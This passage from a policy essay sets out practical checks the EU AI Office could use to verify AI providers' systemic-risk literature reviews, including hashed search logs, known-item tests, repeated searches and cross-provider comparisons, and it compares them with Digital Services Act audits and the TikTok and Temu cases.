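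The AI Office has three channels for outside reports: a public complaint tool, a channel for companies that build on a provider's model, and a confidential tool for whistleblowers who work with providers (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The public can rarely know how a provider searched for evidence. Companies that build on the model might notice that the provider ignored their warnings. Employees are the most likely to know that a literature review was written after the release decision, or that a manager removed an alarming estimate. The Code's signs of a healthy risk culture include reminding staff of the whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against people who report systemic risks to the authorities.

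But whistleblowing only works if someone inside notices the problem and is willing to report it. If nobody was responsible for reading incident reports, nobody may realise the work isn't being done. Officials can look for this gap in the Framework, which has to describe who manages systemic risk. DG CNECT has published a detailed checklist for that part of the Code. The AI Office could publish a similar one for Measure 3.1, and signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in line with its guidance.

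### Five practicable checks

Officials could combine several checks, because a provider can game each one to some degree. The costs below are rough estimates for one systemic risk.

| Check | Cost | How a provider could game it | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search log | Minutes per search for the provider, a few hours of reading for the official | Have a language model write a convincing log afterwards | Collect proof of the log's date when the provider makes it |
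| Known items | Two or three days of expert time, shared across all providers | Look up the items after the request and claim to have known them | Ask for dated traces of each item |
| Repeat of a sample search | About a day per search | Choose narrow terms that give the same results every time but miss a lot | Run a broader search as well |
| Comparison across providers | A standard form and a few days of analysis | Copy the figure that competitors are likely to give | Ask for the data and reasoning behind the figure |
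| Record of changed judgments | About an hour per decision | Record trivial changes, or start from an inflated estimate and lower it | Compare the record with dated versions of tests and safeguards |

A careful literature review already produces a search log, which records the date and number of results for each search. A provider could send the AI Office a cryptographic hash of this log, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters it. The office could later check the log against the hash, without having had to store the confidential file in the meantime. A match would prove that the log existed when the provider sent the hash, but someone could still have made up its contents.

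**Known items.** The scientific panel draws up a confidential list of about 20 reports that a competent search should have found before the release decision. For a model released in December 2026, the list might include AISI's report on its July cyber test and CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2. It should also include lesser-known reports, such as a national agency's Polish-language report on hospital attacks. The provider has to show when it found each report and what it did with it.

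Suppose the pass mark is 15 out of 20. A provider whose searches typically find 90% of such items would pass about 99% of the time, one whose searches find 70% would pass about 42% of the time, and one whose searches find half would pass about 2% of the time. The test therefore separates very good searches from very poor ones but is much less informative about those in between. These figures assume that the provider finds or misses each item independently, but a team that never searches in Polish, for example, will miss all the Polish reports.

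Officials could add a few real reports that appeared only after the release decision. If a provider claimed to have used them before that decision, its answer would be false. Officials could also use the overlap between the two lists to estimate how much both searches missed.

**Repeating a sample of searches.** An official picks some searches from the log at random, runs them again with the same terms and date limits, and compares the number and content of the results with the log. The comparison is needed because an invented search may use sensible terms. This check works for research databases but not for ordinary search engines, whose results change constantly. A small sample will probably catch a provider that invented many of its logged searches but may miss one that invented only a few. If half the searches were invented, a sample of five would include at least one of them 97% of the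 time. If one in ten were invented, the chance would be about 41%, and the official would need a sample of 22 to raise it to 90%.

The AI Office receives every signatory's report, so it can compare providers' estimates of quantities that should hardly depend on who is estimating them. Suppose five providers estimate that European hospitals face 1,500, 2,000, 2,500, 3,000 and 90 serious attempted attacks a year. The last figure is about 22 times lower than the median. That provider may have missed a major source, counted only successful attacks, or found better evidence than the others. If all five had hired the same consultant, though, close agreement would be weak evidence that their estimates were accurate.

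*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) proposes a related tool, a public list, maintained by the AI Office, of the steps at which developers have to make value judgments. Each provider would explain what it chose and why. One example is OpenAI's decision, in some tests of GPT-6 Astra, to count refusals as successes, which avoids underestimating what the model can do. For external evidence, the list could include when to stop searching and how to treat an incident with an unknown cause. Providers would remain free to choose, but officials could see which companies consistently made the less cautious choice.

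**Record of changed judgments.** For each important decision, the provider records its earlier estimate, the new evidence, the revised estimate and any resulting change to a test or safeguard. After Anthropic's disclosure in July, for example, a provider might have added accidental attacks during testing to its risk model and disconnected its practice networks from the internet. Officials could check the disconnection against the networks' configuration history, which is harder to fake than a written claim. A provider that recorded no changes through the summer of 2026 would need to explain why, though good evidence sometimes confirms what a company already believed.

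The AI Office probably has enough staff for these checks. If 15 providers each submitted two reports a year on the four specified risks, the Office would have 120 risk analyses to examine. At five working days each, that would take 600 working days a year, the workload of about three full-time staff. It could take much longer if providers dispute the findings or send thousands of pages. Officials in the safety unit also have incidents to investigate and models to evaluate. They could start with a random sample of reports and examine cyber offence more often than risks that a new model barely affects.

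### Whether checks reward paperwork

Christoph warns that the EU's enforcement could produce paperwork that satisfies a legal requirement without providing useful safety information. The AI Office's checks could have this effect if officials prefer long records, because companies will then hire people to produce them. A less expert team could record 5,000 search results and understand few of them, while a researcher who has followed ransomware gangs for ten years may know far more than any log could show.

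The threat of fines can also make people less candid, as it can with incident reports. Company lawyers might advise staff to discuss doubts about an estimate only by telephone, which would keep some of the most useful information out of the risk assessment.

If a provider keeps no record of a search, officials can't tell whether it took place. If they accepted providers' word, a careless provider could claim to have done the same work as a careful one and spend the money elsewhere. Written records also help the provider itself, because a new team can't judge whether it can reuse an old literature review without knowing what it covered and when it was done.

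This is a convincing case for keeping a short, dated record, but not for judging providers by how much they record. The AI Office should accept any reliable trace, including an old email, and give more weight to the known items and to the effects on decisions than to how the log looks. It could also give providers a reason to write down their doubts by announcing that it will treat gaps they record themselves more leniently than gaps that officials discover.

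### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act already requires very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess their systemic risks at least once a year. They must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and, unlike signatories of the Code, pay for an independent audit every year.

| | Digital Services Act | Safety and Security chapter of the Code |
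|---|---|---|
| Outside audit of the risk assessment | Compulsory every year | External assurance "as appropriate" |
| Examination of sources | Auditors examine which information the platform used and how it collected it | No equivalent rule |
| Result | A positive, positive with comments or negative opinion | No standard grade |
| Publication | Risk assessment and audit reports, with confidential parts removed | Summaries only if necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks |

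Under the Commission's detailed audit rules, auditors also examine whether the platform relied on scientific findings and tested its assumptions with the groups most affected. An audit of Measure 3.1 would need to check much the same things. An AI provider could voluntarily buy such an audit under the Code's provisions on assurance, and the AI Office could encourage this by asking fewer questions of providers that do.

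Platforms choose and pay their auditors, so audit firms have a reason to avoid offending them. The Digital Services Act reduces this problem by prohibiting fees that depend on the result and limiting a firm to ten consecutive years with the same platform. It also bars firms that have recently sold the platform other services related to the subject of the audit. AI providers would have fewer independent firms to choose from, because few auditors understand frontier models.

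Two of the Commission's cases suggest that a missing assessment is easier to deal with than a poor one. In April 2024, the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok for launching a rewards programme in France and Spain without first submitting a risk assessment. TikTok agreed to withdraw the programme from the EU, and the Commission made that commitment binding in August, less than four months later. The Commission's case against the online marketplace Temu, which had submitted an assessment, took nine months to reach preliminary findings in July 2025. The cases differ in other ways, including TikTok's willingness to settle, but judging an assessment's quality clearly requires more evidence than establishing that none was submitted.

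In the Temu case, the Commission compared the company's assessment with a mystery shopping exercise, in which buyers were very likely to find illegal products, such as unsafe baby toys. The known-item test would similarly compare an AI provider's account with evidence that officials gathered independently. The Commission also criticised Temu for relying on general information about the industry instead of details about its own marketplace. An AI provider could make the same mistake with an excellent literature review that said little about its own model, so officials also need to check how the provider connected the literature to the model.
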